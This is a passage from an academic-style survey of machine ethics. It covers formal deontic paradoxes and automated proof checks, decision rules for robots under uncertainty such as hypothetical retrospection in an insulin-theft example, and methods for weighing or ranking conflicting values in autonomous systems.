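When they assumed that the ranking of worlds is transitive, Sledgehammer proved a contradiction. By P2, some B-world is at least as good as every A+-world and every other B-world. By P1, some A+-world is at least as good as every A-world. Transitivity then makes the B-world at least as good as every A-world too, so B is permissible given A or B. This contradicts P0, under which B is forbidden given A or B.

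Without assuming transitivity, Nitpick found a model with three worlds. The B-world is better than the A+-world, the A+-world is as good as the A-world, and the A-world is better than the B-world. The A+-world also counts as an A-world in this model, because the encoding doesn't prevent one world from containing both populations. This flaw is harmless, since all three premises remain true if the two populations are put in different worlds.

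### Weaker forms of transitivity

Parent and Benzmüller then tried conditions on worlds that are weaker than transitivity. Acyclicity forbids only circles in which each world is strictly better than the next. Quasi-transitivity requires "better than" to be transitive, but not "equally good". It suits someone who can't taste the difference between one spoonful of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can between one and three. The interval order condition, which is stronger, fits worlds whose values are known only to within a range, so that one is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's.

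They also varied the definition of the best worlds. A world is maximal if no other is strictly better, which allows for worlds that can't be compared. A third rule, due to David Lewis, makes ψ obligatory given φ if some world has both φ and ψ and every φ-world at least as good as that one also has ψ. This rule doesn't require a best world. The table shows whether the three premises can be true together.

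| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimal worlds | Maximal worlds | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acyclicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quasi-transitivity | Yes | Only with infinitely many worlds | Yes |
| Interval order | No | No | No |
| Transitivity | No | Only with infinitely many worlds | No |
| Transitivity, all worlds comparable | No | No | No |

In their summary, they recommend both acyclicity and quasi-transitivity as ways to avoid the paradox, whichever rule is used. But according to their results, only acyclicity works under all three rules in finite models.

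Even where quasi-transitivity works, it makes "better than" transitive only for worlds, not for populations. The premises state that A is better than B and B is better than A+. If "better than" were transitive for populations, A would be better than A+, which contradicts P1. Quasi-transitivity can hold for worlds only because a population may exist in several worlds, some ranked higher than others. With finitely many worlds, the optimal rule also requires some of them to be incomparable, because otherwise the optimal worlds are the maximal ones and the contradiction returns. Someone who rejects Temkin's proposal because it makes the comparison of populations intransitive would therefore have the same objection to quasi-transitivity.

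Acyclicity is a more modest proposal. It allows A to be better than B, B to be better than A+, and A+ and A to be equally good. An agent who only moves to strictly better populations will go from A+ to B to A and stop. But if the agent also accepts exchanges between equally good populations, it can move from A back to A+ and start again.

The results for maximal worlds also show the limits of automation. Sledgehammer proved the contradiction for both transitivity and quasi-transitivity in models with up to seven worlds, but timed out on larger ones. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that under either condition, any model of the premises must contain an infinite series of B-worlds, each better than the last. Nitpick had found no such model because it searches only finite ones.

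An infinite model avoids the paradox, but the maximal rule can then make everything obligatory. If every B-world is worse than another B-world, no B-world is maximal. The rule makes something obligatory when it is true in all the best worlds, and if there are none, everything meets that condition. Under this rule, a caretaker who can always plant one more tree is therefore obliged both to plant trees and not to plant them. A check in Isabelle confirmed that a conflict of duties under the rule makes everything else obligatory too. Parent and Benzmüller regard the infinite solution as questionable for this reason.

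## Deciding when outcomes are uncertain

Neither Horty's logic nor the doctor's program takes account of probabilities. A machine in a home or on a road can rarely predict exactly what its actions will lead to, so its programmer also needs a rule for choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes. The machine could maximise expected utility, choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, or reason only from what is known. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, count combining uncertain outcomes as a form of moral aggregation, alongside combining values. On this view, two programmers who agree on every fact and probability can still disagree morally about which rule to use.

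### Expected utility in a household robot

Cloos (2005), in *The Utilibot Project*, sketched a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and protect its owner's health by maximising expected utility. Critics had objected that act utilitarianism requires an agent to do what will turn out best, which nobody can know in advance. Cloos replied that an act's actual results determine only whether it was right, while the robot would choose what to do by expected utility.

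The owner wears sensors that send readings to the robot, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and temperature. The robot interprets these readings with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure. A second network covers dangers in the house, including wet floors and carbon monoxide, and a third adds the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their outcomes.

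The robot also has to plan ahead, because an action now can affect which actions are safe later. Cloos therefore turns the networks into a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. An algorithm then computes a policy, which specifies what to do in every state the robot might enter.

Cloos measures utility by vital signs, from –1000 for death to +1000 for perfect readings. A body temperature of 108°F (42°C) or more counts as –1000, and he suggests that 104°F (40°C), a high fever, might count as –800. If the outcome of every action were certain, the robot would only need to rank death below fever and fever below health. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between the utilities matter too. Suppose a treatment cures 11 per cent of feverish patients and kills the rest. Its expected utility is 0.11 × 1000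 – 0.89 × 1000 = –780, which is better than –800, so the robot would give it. If the fever counted as +900 instead, the treatment would have to cure more than 95 per cent of patients.

The first version of the Utilibot would monitor only one person, so it would weigh risks without adding up different people's welfare. Cloos planned to include a second person in the third version.

### The least bad worst case

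A more cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. It resembles the principle of least bad consequence in the doctor's program, but compares whole outcomes instead of single events.

Suppose the robot can mop the kitchen now or at night, when its owner is asleep. A clean floor is worth 10 by lunchtime and 4 by the next morning. If the robot mops now, there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner slips and breaks a hip, an outcome worth –500.

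| | Mop now | Mop at night |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.99 × 10 – 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 | 4 |
| Worst outcome | –500 | 4 |

A robot that maximises expected utility mops now, and one that follows the worst-case rule waits until night. If the chance of a fall were 2 per cent, the expected utility of mopping now would drop to –0.2 and both robots would wait. The first robot switches to waiting at just under 1.2 per cent, so it needs a fairly accurate estimate of the risk.

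The worst-case robot needs no estimate, only a ranking of the outcomes, so the programmer doesn't have to assign an exact value to a fever. But it would wait until night even if the chance of a fall were one in a million. Its choice also depends heavily on which remote possibilities the programmer has listed. If mopping at any hour might cause a short circuit that burns down the house, both options have the same worst outcome, and the rule permits both even if mopping now is far more likely to cause a fall.

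### Reasoning from what the agent knows

*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (2021), by Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, represents uncertainty without probabilities. It uses Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque's extension of the situation calculus, which adds a fluent *K(s′, s)*, meaning that in situation *s* the agent considers situation *s′* possible. The agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. A sensing action leaves the world unchanged but rules out the situations that don't match what the agent has sensed.

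In the main example, an autonomous car can't stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It can go straight on, which kills the pedestrian, or swerve left into a side road. Two people are crossing the side road, but the car doesn't know this. It can also look left before it decides. If the car considers it possible that the side road is empty and possible that two people are there, its options compare as follows.

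| | Side road empty | Two people there |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 death | 1 death |
| Swerve left | No deaths | 2 deaths |
| Look left, then choose | No deaths | 1 death |

Looking first is at least as good as either alternative in both situations, and better than each of them in one. The car can therefore select this option without an estimate of how likely the side road is to be empty, as long as looking leaves enough time to swerve.

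To apply the method, a programmer specifies what the agent knows at the start, the axioms for the actions, a goal, and a function that ranks states by how morally good they are. *Toward A Logical Theory of Fairness and Bias* (2023) describes the resulting ethical principles in terms of the "desirable" states that define them. In the first of two consequentialist versions, a plan is acceptable if the agent can carry it out, it achieves the goal, and its final state is morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The second version considers all the action sequences that lead to the goal. Pagnucco and colleagues add duties, which take priority over consequences.

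If the car could not look left, the programmer would have to choose between minimising expected deaths and following the worst-case rule. Swerving is better if the side road is empty and worse if it isn't. A car that minimised expected deaths would swerve if the chance of two people being there was below one half, while a car that followed the worst-case rule would go straight.

### Looking back from each outcome

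The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. Before making a choice, the decision-maker imagines looking back on it from the end of each major foreseeable outcome and asks whether it was defensible given what they knew when they made it. If it wasn't defensible in some outcome, Hansson calls this negative retrospection. He avoids the word "regret" because people also regret things they could not have foreseen. He says the decision-maker should look for an option that never leads to negative retrospection or, if none exists, the option that is most acceptable across its more probable outcomes.

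For example, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they get nothing, but they can defend the choice because they had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If they take the apple, they give up that chance. The procedure therefore recommends the toss.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, implements hypothetical retrospection as a program. Each possible outcome provides an argument that the choice leading to it was acceptable. An argument for choice A attacks an argument for choice B if A's outcome is better than B's and A also had the higher expected utility beforehand. The second condition protects sensible choices that turn out badly. For a moral rule, A's argument attacks B's if B's outcome breaks the rule and A's doesn't, and B was also more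 likely to break it. A choice's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes whose arguments are not attacked, and the program selects the choice with the highest acceptability.

They tested the program on an automated university library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' data. If the system recommends the book, the student reads it with probability 0.6. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so a recommendation raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

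If passing is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the program recommends the book. It still does if discovery counts as –1, since 0.54 – 0.05 = 0.49 is more than 0.3. If discovery counts as –5, the total drops to 0.29 and the program ignores the book. Kolker and colleagues then returned to counting only the student's success and added a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every outcome, so its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book is hard to defend only if the student fails, so its acceptability is 0.3 and the program now chooses it.

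Hansson also objects to expected utility because it puts every outcome on one numerical scale. A holiday is worth more than an apple, but it is hard to say how many times more, and raising the offer from 1,000 apples to 1,001 hardly makes it more tempting. Kolker and colleagues therefore let programmers sort outcomes into classes, where any amount of good in a higher class outweighs every amount in a lower one. This removes the need for an exchange rate, but it gives small chances too much weight. With holidays in the higher class, the program would recommend giving up the apple for a one-in-a-million chance of a holiday. Hansson's defence of the losing toss would no longer apply, because it relied on the chance being a good one.

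### The lost insulin

In 2025 they extended the procedure from single actions to policies, using a story about two people with diabetes. Hal has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour. He can also take insulin from Carla's house without permission, but Carla may then die for lack of it, and what he finds may not be enough to save him. Each death counts as –10.

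| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | –10 |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | –10 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.1 | –20 |
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | –10 |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.6 | –10 |

The expected utility of stealing is –1.5 – 1.5 – 2 = –5. If Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84, so the expected utility of waiting is –8.4. An act utilitarian who goes by expected utility would therefore have Hal steal. Under the worst-case rule, he should wait, because then at most one person dies.

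The 2025 version selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability. For a single theory, this is the probability of ending in an outcome whose argument is attacked by another. Stealing has the higher expected utility, so only arguments for stealing can attack. The outcome in which Hal steals and both live is better than the two in which he waits and dies, so its argument attacks theirs, and waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 0 because no argument for waiting can attack it, even in the outcome where both die.

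Hal could also wait an hour and steal only if he is still alive. This policy has an expected utility of 0.6 × –10 + 0.4 × –5 = –8 and a non-acceptability of 0.76, so stealing at once is still best.

When utilitarianism is the only theory considered, hypothetical retrospection always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Nothing can attack that policy, so its non-acceptability is 0. Any policy with a lower expected utility must have at least one outcome worse than the top policy's best outcome, so the top policy attacks it there and its non-acceptability is above 0. The procedure gives a utilitarian a new way to explain a decision, but it changes the decision only when another theory is involved.

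### Adding a ban on stealing

The second theory in the story forbids stealing, however small the chance of it. The programmer can rank it above, below, or equal to utilitarianism. A higher-ranked theory that prefers a policy blocks lower-ranked theories' attacks on that policy. If the ban ranks higher, it therefore blocks the utilitarian attacks on waiting, and Hal waits. Hal steals if the ranking is reversed.

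When the two theories rank equally, no attacks are blocked, and the planner adds up the probabilities for both theories. Every outcome of stealing breaks the ban and no outcome of waiting does, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 1.0. Waiting stays at 0.84, so Hal waits, even though stealing has the higher expected utility.

The two theories are not equally strong, even though they have equal rank. A policy of certain theft always gets a non-acceptability of 1.0 from the ban, while the utilitarian attacks on waiting add up to at most 1.0, so in a choice between these two policies, stealing can never be more acceptable than waiting, only equally acceptable. The number of lives at stake makes no difference. If a thousand other people shared Hal's fate, waiting would still have a non-acceptability of 0.84, because the procedure adds up the probabilities of outcomes that are hard to defend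 without weighing how bad they are.

The planner's description defines non-acceptability in two ways and treats them as equivalent. In words, it is the probability, for each theory, of reaching an outcome with negative retrospection. The formula instead multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on its argument:

*N*(π) = Σ *P*(*h*) × (number of attacks on *h*), over the outcomes *h* of policy π

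Both definitions give 0.84 for waiting, because only one argument attacks each bad outcome. For stealing, the formula gives 3 × 1.0 = 3.0, because all three arguments for waiting attack each argument for stealing. The definition in words gives 1.0, which matches the published diagram of the case.

Hal waits under either definition, but the formula can make the verdict depend on irrelevant details. Suppose the programmer divides the outcome in which Hal steals and both live into four, one for each kind of weather, although the weather affects nobody. Four arguments now attack each bad outcome of waiting, so waiting scores 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. Stealing still scores 3.0, which is now the lower score, so the formula selects it. The planner's algorithm avoids this problem by pooling outcomes that have the same value under every theory, but it would not pool these four if rain made one slightly worse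 than another.

### The larger experiment

The designers tested the planner on a longer version of the story. Hal now has to survive for 200 minutes, divided into ten-minute steps, and has a 60 per cent chance of dying at each step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone catches him and forces him to wait. If he gets there, he has to search for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. Once Carla's insulin is gone, she has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. The designers replaced the single utilitarian theory with two, one that counts only Hal's welfare and one that counts only Carla's.

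The planner first discards any policy if another is at least as good under every theory and better under at least one. It then applies hypothetical retrospection to the rest. In the runs below, eight policies remained.

| Theories | Selected policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal and Carla equal, with a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
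| The same, but compensation excuses the theft | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

An act utilitarian who added together the published expected utilities for Hal and Carla would prefer setting out to steal over waiting by only 0.18. Setting out to steal gives –8.93 for Hal and –1.10 for Carla, a total of –10.03, while waiting gives –10.21 for Hal and 0 for Carla. If a death again counts as –10, setting out to steal raises Hal's chance of survival by 12.8 percentage points and gives Carla about an 11 per cent chance of dying. The 12.8 per cent equals 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, the probability that Hal survives two steps and nobody catches him.

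These numbers also help explain the non-acceptability scores. The 0.109 must come from attacks by the theory that counts Carla's welfare, and it is close to her chance of dying. The designers suggest that it comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their own rule allows no attack on Hal's behalf, because no other policy gives him a higher expected utility. The ban adds 0.128, the probability of the theft, so the program seems to have followed the definition in words instead of counting attacks. Compensation reduces the ban's addition to 0.038, or 30 per cent of 0.128, because the large sum has a 30 per cent chance of not covering the cost. The compensation run's score of 0.147 makes sense only if Carla's theory and Hal's ranked equally, although the published results list Carla's below Hal's.

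In the short story, the ban makes Hal wait, but here he still sets out to steal. Waiting almost certainly kills him, so its non-acceptability is close to 1. The ban adds only 0.128 to the score for stealing, because Hal will probably die or get caught before he can steal anything. Someone who thinks stealing is absolutely wrong would hardly accept a plan to steal just because it is likely to fail.

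The planner can also take ordinary goals and costs into account. Without a limit, a system that managed a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company went bankrupt, because each donation would be morally better than none. To prevent this, the planner discards policies whose expected cost exceeds a set budget. In the insulin story, each step cost 1 and the budget was 18.5, and the planner chose the policy that was best for Carla within that limit.

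The longer story has 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner explored 243 of them in the runs without a budget. All the runs took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop. The designers expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems. If two policies each have two possible results at each of 20 steps, checking every course of events under one against every course under the other could take about a trillion comparisons. The insulin story stays small partly because many courses of events lead to the same few states.

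### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in the insulin story are given, but a real system would have to obtain them. Jeremy asks its user for them. Cloos planned to take the Utilibot's starting values from experts, case studies and statistics, and to adjust them with a medical questionnaire and sensor readings. The statistics usually group people by age, race and sex, so the robot's estimates may fit its owner badly until it has observed that person for a while.

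A robot can also predict the consequences of its actions by simulating them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot that does this with an internal simulation called a consequence engine. A single simulation gives one predicted outcome. To get probabilities, the robot would have to run many simulations with different assumptions, and someone would have to decide how often each assumption should occur.

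People can often say only that an outcome is likely or unlikely. Kolker and colleagues let programmers enter such words, then translate them into probability ranges using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. On this scale, "probable" means 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5. These ranges can be too wide to settle a case. In the library example with discovery valued at –5, the program should recommend the book if the chance of discovery is below 4.8 per cent and ignore it if the chance is higher. "Almost certainly not" covers 2 to 12 per cent, so it is compatible with both verdicts.

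The utilitarian verdict on the lost insulin is much less sensitive. If the other numbers stay the same, stealing has the higher expected utility whenever Hal's chance of dying in each hour is above about 29 per cent, so the estimate of 60 per cent could be far too high without changing the verdict. A program could calculate such limits for every decision and ask a person for help when its estimate is close to a limit.

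This would not reveal outcomes that are missing from the model, since a program in effect gives them a probability of zero. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes a framework that would combine probabilistic reasoning with explicit knowledge about the world. General knowledge could help a robot derive some missing outcomes. For example, a rule that anyone may slip on a wet floor would also cover a visitor the programmer hadn't thought of, though the robot would still need an estimate of how likely a visit is.

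## Trading off values inside the calculation

Even when a program predicts the outcome of each plan exactly, the values it is programmed to promote can conflict, because no plan is best for all of them. The program can combine the values in a weighted sum, as the doctor's program does. It can also rank them lexicographically, so that a lower value only breaks ties left by a higher one. Or it can keep every undominated plan, meaning every plan for which no other plan is better on at least one value and at least as good on the rest.

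The treatments differ in how far they assume values can be compared. A weighted sum assumes a fixed rate of exchange between values, so enough of one makes up for any loss of another. A ranking assumes that no amount of a lower value makes up for a loss of a higher one. The undominated test assumes the least, because it compares safety only with safety and property only with property.

### The burning building

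Limarga and colleagues apply their rules to a robot in a building full of employees, where a fire has just started on the top floor. The robot can evacuate everyone, extinguish the fire, or trigger the alarm and call the fire department. Employees get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows as long as the fire burns. If the robot uses each action at most once, it has 15 possible plans.

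When only the employees' safety counts, the utilitarian rule permits the five plans that begin with evacuation. These include evacuating everyone and then letting the building burn, which is allowed because property adds nothing to the score.

Limarga and colleagues then combine the two values in one score, with a penalty for injuries and a reward for extinguishing the fire. In the four plans that pass, the robot evacuates and extinguishes the fire in either order, with or without calling the fire department afterwards. These four must tie for the highest score, so the injuries from fighting the fire first must count for exactly as much as the damage from evacuating first.

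This can happen even with a simple scoring, which differs from the one Limarga and colleagues used but permits the same plans. The robot loses one point for each action it takes before evacuating, one for each action it takes before extinguishing the fire, and three for never doing one of them.

| Plan | Points lost for safety | Points lost for property | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate, extinguish | 0 | 1 | –1 |
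| Extinguish, evacuate | 1 | 0 | –1 |
| Evacuate, call, extinguish | 0 | 2 | –2 |
| Extinguish, call, evacuate | 2 | 0 | –2 |
| Evacuate only | 0 | 3 | –3 |
| Call, evacuate, extinguish | 1 | 2 | –3 |

Making a call at the end of a plan doesn't change its score, so four plans tie for the highest. A small change in the weight given to safety would break the tie. If each point lost for safety counted as 1.01, extinguishing the fire first would score –1.01, and only the two plans that evacuate first would pass. If it counted as 0.99, only the two that extinguish the fire first would pass.

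Limarga and colleagues ask when it is acceptable to let someone get injured to prevent severe damage, and offer ranking the values as another approach. With safety ranked first, the program takes the five plans that are best for safety and picks the two with the least damage. Both evacuate first and extinguish the fire next. The program rejects the plan with a call between these steps because the fire burns for longer.

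On the simple scoring, the undominated test permits the same four plans as the sum. The two orders have equal sums, but they pass the undominated test because each is better than the other for one value. The test doesn't weigh the values against each other, so changing a weight from 1 to 1.01 has no effect on its result.

In their last variant, Limarga and colleagues use the harm-avoidance rule and treat injury and damage as equal harms. As with the flooded cellar, the rule permits no plan, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both. Avoiding injury requires evacuating first, and avoiding damage requires extinguishing the fire first. "Equal" here means that either harm is enough to rule out a plan, not that the two harms have the same weight.

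The rule's list of harms does not record degrees of harm, so a robot that evacuates everyone and then puts out the fire gets the same damage score as one that evacuates everyone and leaves the fire burning. Applying the undominated test to this list instead would permit all ten plans that begin with evacuating or extinguishing, including those that never do the other task.

### Where weights come from

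Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) illustrate a problem with weights in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, which describes the planner that handled the lost insulin. If an injury counts as –10 and a death as –100, ten injuries are as bad as one death and eleven are worse, which they think conflicts with intuition. Setting a death at –10,000 only raises the number of injuries that equal it to a thousand, and every finite value has some such limit. Like Hansson, they also object to putting every outcome on one scale, and they add that there is no agreed method for doing so.

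Part of the problem in this example is that "injury" covers both a bruise and a broken spine. A programmer can split injuries into several categories with separate weights, and the rate for broken spines may then look reasonable, but enough bruises will still have the same total weight as a death.

Another way to get weights is to ask the people affected. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose users rate considerations from 1 to 5. The robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for help finding a pharmacy. By Alice's ratings, her claim is worth 7 (4 for the child and 3 for the urgency) and Bob's is worth 2 for his age. By Bob's ratings, her claim is worth 8 (5 + 3) and his is worth 4. Both sets of ratings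 favour Alice, so the robot carries on helping her. If the ratings don't lead to an agreement, the robot follows a default rule such as first come, first served.

Adding ratings treats them as amounts, although users may have meant only to rank the considerations. Alice gives 5 to people with health conditions, 3 to people in a hurry and 3 to people who are anxious in crowds. Someone who is both anxious and in a hurry therefore scores 6 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition. If the highest rating were worth 7 points instead of 5, Alice's ranking of the considerations would be the same, but the person with the health condition would go first.

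A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise whatever the weights are. Suppose one plan scores 10 for safety and 0 for property, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Neither of the other plans matches the third on both values. But if safety has weight *w* and property has weight 1 – *w*, the first plan scores 10*w* and the second scores 10(1 – *w*). One of these is always at least 5, while the third plan always scores 4. A utilitarian can accept this if the scores measure how much good each plan does. If the first few points of safety matter more than the last few, the scores are wrong, and the programmer should correct them before adding them up.

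Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, adds the practical concern that a complicated scoring function can hide a preference between two values. He imagines a chess program that settles for a draw because it would lose against best play, although its team needs a win. An explicit ranking of values would show whether the program put its own record above the team's result, but a score with dozens of weighted terms might not.

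### Ranking instead of weighing

Ranking values requires putting them in order but not setting an exchange rate between them. Bench-Capon suggests basing the order on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food and shelter come first, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. He tries this on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. An agent can work all summer and have food in winter, or play and risk starving. An agent that considered only immediate pleasure would play. In the hierarchy, food is among the most basic needs and playing alone is among the least, so the agent ought to work.

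In winter, an agent that played asks another that worked to share its food. The hierarchy seems to require the worker to share, since survival is a more basic need than feasting. Bench-Capon argues that refusing may still be right, because agents who can always count on being fed have no reason to work. The worker's decision therefore depends on the effects over many years as well as on which need is more basic.

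If deaths rank above injuries, no number of injuries can equal a death, so the problem with –10 and –100 disappears. But any gain in the higher value then outweighs any loss in the lower one, as with holidays and apples. A plan that makes one death very slightly less likely therefore ranks above a plan that prevents a million serious injuries.

The lower value also loses nearly all its influence when the higher one is measured finely. Damage affected the verdict in the burning building case only because five plans tied for safety. Suppose calling the fire department before fighting the fire lowered the risk of an injury from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The ranking would then permit only the plan to evacuate, call and then extinguish the fire, however much more of the building burned during the call.

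A programmer could try to prevent this by treating small differences in safety as ties, for example differences in risk of less than 1 in 10,000, but then the comparisons can become circular.

| Plan | Risk of injury per 10,000 | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 1 |

B is better than A, because they tie for safety and B does less damage. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C, because A is safer and the gap in risk between them, 1.6, is too large to count as a tie. Each plan is worse than one of the others, so a rule that permits only unbeaten plans permits none of them. Sorting the risks into fixed bands removes the circle, but then a tiny difference in risk across the edge of a band outweighs any amount of damage.

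### Whether anyone can avoid a rate

The undominated test needs neither an exchange rate between values nor a ranking of them, but it often leaves many plans to choose from. If 100 plans had random, independent scores on each value, about 5 of them would be undominated on average with two values, 14 with three and 44 with five. The program can carry out only one plan, so it still needs a way to choose among those left.

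A utilitarian can argue that any method of choosing a plan implies limits on the rate at which it trades one value for another, even if nobody writes that rate down. Suppose a city can fit sprinklers in a warehouse for £3 million and repair the fire doors in a school for £1 million, and each measure would save one life. Doing neither implies that the city values a life at no more than £1 million. Repairing only the doors implies a value between £1 million and £3 million, and doing both implies at least £3 million.

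Refusing to set a rate can also be wasteful. Suppose the city fits the sprinklers in one year and rejects the doors in the next. Neither choice is dominated on its own, since the first saves a life and the second saves money. Together they are dominated, because repairing the doors and skipping the sprinklers would have saved one life for £2 million less. Applying any single rate to both decisions would have prevented this. The city could also have avoided it by comparing combinations of measures, but only if it had known about both measures in advance. A machine that makes thousands of separate decisions will rarely have information about all its later options, so the argument for a fixed rate is stronger for such a machine than for someone facing a single hard choice.

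People who think some values share no scale can accept all this arithmetic. They would say it describes what the city did but doesn't show that there was a correct rate to follow. They can also argue that neither evacuating first nor fighting the fire first was better, and that the two weren't equal either. If they were exactly equal, saving one extra chair by fighting the fire first would settle the choice, but someone who finds the original choice hard is unlikely to think a chair settles it.

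A utilitarian can reply that a person who is unsure of the correct rate will also be unmoved by a chair, because the chair's value is small compared with their doubt about the rate. We therefore can't tell from the example whether there is no rate or just one that nobody knows.

A programmer could respond to either view by setting a range of rates and permitting every plan that is best at some rate within it. In the simple scoring of the burning building, if a point lost for safety counts as much as 0.5 to 2 points lost for property, the robot may evacuate first or fight the fire first. If the range is 2 to 10, the robot must evacuate first. This method gives definite answers in more cases than the undominated test and doesn't depend on an exact tie, but someone has to choose the ends of the range.

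### Arguments for different audiences

Bench-Capon holds that preferences between values may be subjective even if the values themselves are not. If so, people with different rankings can reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. His earlier paper, *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of two people who disagree about raising income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because they think enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept the other has a good argument and still think their own value matters more.

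He built on a model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, in which arguments attack one another and an attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. In value-based argumentation, each argument also promotes or defends a value, and an audience is one possible ranking of the values. *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) defines an attack as successful only if the audience does not prefer the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. An audience that ranks equality above enterprise can therefore keep the argument for raising the tax.

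Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the method to a British debate about speeding. Too many people die on the roads, and many motorists break the speed limits. The government can install speed cameras, educate motorists or do nothing. The values at stake are life, compliance with the law, freedom (here mainly privacy) and the government's budget.

The analysis starts from two factual assumptions, that motorists will slow down and that slower driving will save lives. Cameras and education then each have two arguments in their favour, one from life and one from compliance. An argument from freedom attacks both arguments for cameras because cameras intrude on privacy, and an argument from the budget attacks both arguments for education because education costs money. If compliance ranks last, the verdict depends on how life ranks against freedom and the budget.

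| Ranking, with compliance last | Cameras | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Life above freedom and budget | Defensible | Defensible |
| Budget, life, freedom | Defensible | Defeated |
| Freedom, life, budget | Defeated | Defensible |
| Life below freedom and budget | Defeated | Defeated |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon work through the second row in detail. Life ranks above freedom, so the attack from privacy fails and the government may install cameras to save lives. The budget ranks above life, so the attack from cost succeeds and rules out education. In the last row, the government's ranking rules out every way of saving lives.

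For the third row, they print the order as freedom, budget, life, compliance and conclude that the government would educate motorists. Under that order, their rule would let the budget argument defeat education, so their conclusion requires life to rank above the budget, as it does in the table. In the first row, they lean towards education because it does not affect privacy. But cameras would likewise not affect the budget, so this choice needs a further reason, such as money being plentiful or freedom ranking above the budget.

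The factual assumptions matter as much as the ranking of values. If motorists kept speeding, cameras would no longer save lives or improve compliance, but in this model they would help the budget. An audience that puts the budget first would still install them, though for a different reason.

The model records whether an option promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged, but not by how much, so the argument from life is equally strong whether cameras save one person a year or 500. An audience that ranks life above freedom must accept cameras on every street to save one life. For any single audience, the method therefore has the same weakness as a lexicographic ranking. Each argument also promotes only one value, so the gains in life and compliance can't combine against the loss of privacy. *Preference-based argumentation* (2007) extends the method to arguments that promote several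 values.

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it. Suppose X and Y are arguments from safety and Z is an argument from property. X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, and Z attacks X. If property ranks higher, Y's attack on Z fails. If safety ranks higher, Z's attack on X fails, so X defeats Y, and Y can no longer defeat Z. Both audiences accept Z, although they disagree about X and Y. For a single audience, a program can quickly work out which arguments to accept, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments from the same value. Checking whether every audience would accept an argument is co-NP-complete, and ten values allow 3,628,800 rankings.

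Groups often have to act together even though their members rank values differently. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) address this problem in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. Suppose three officials must decide about the speed cameras, and all of them put compliance last. The first ranks the other values as budget, life, freedom, the second as life, freedom, budget, and the third as freedom, budget, life. If they vote on each pair of values, a majority puts budget above life, life above freedom and freedom above budget, so the results form a circle instead of a ranking. If they vote on the options instead, two accept cameras and only one accepts education.

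## Combining utilitarian verdicts with duties and rival theories

Weights and rankings resolve conflicts between values that a program already counts. The utilitarian verdict can also conflict with something outside the calculation, such as a duty not to kill or a moral theory that rejects adding up welfare. Researchers have designed several kinds of program to handle these conflicts. The designs tend to agree when some option satisfies every requirement, so it is more useful to compare how they handle cases where no option does.

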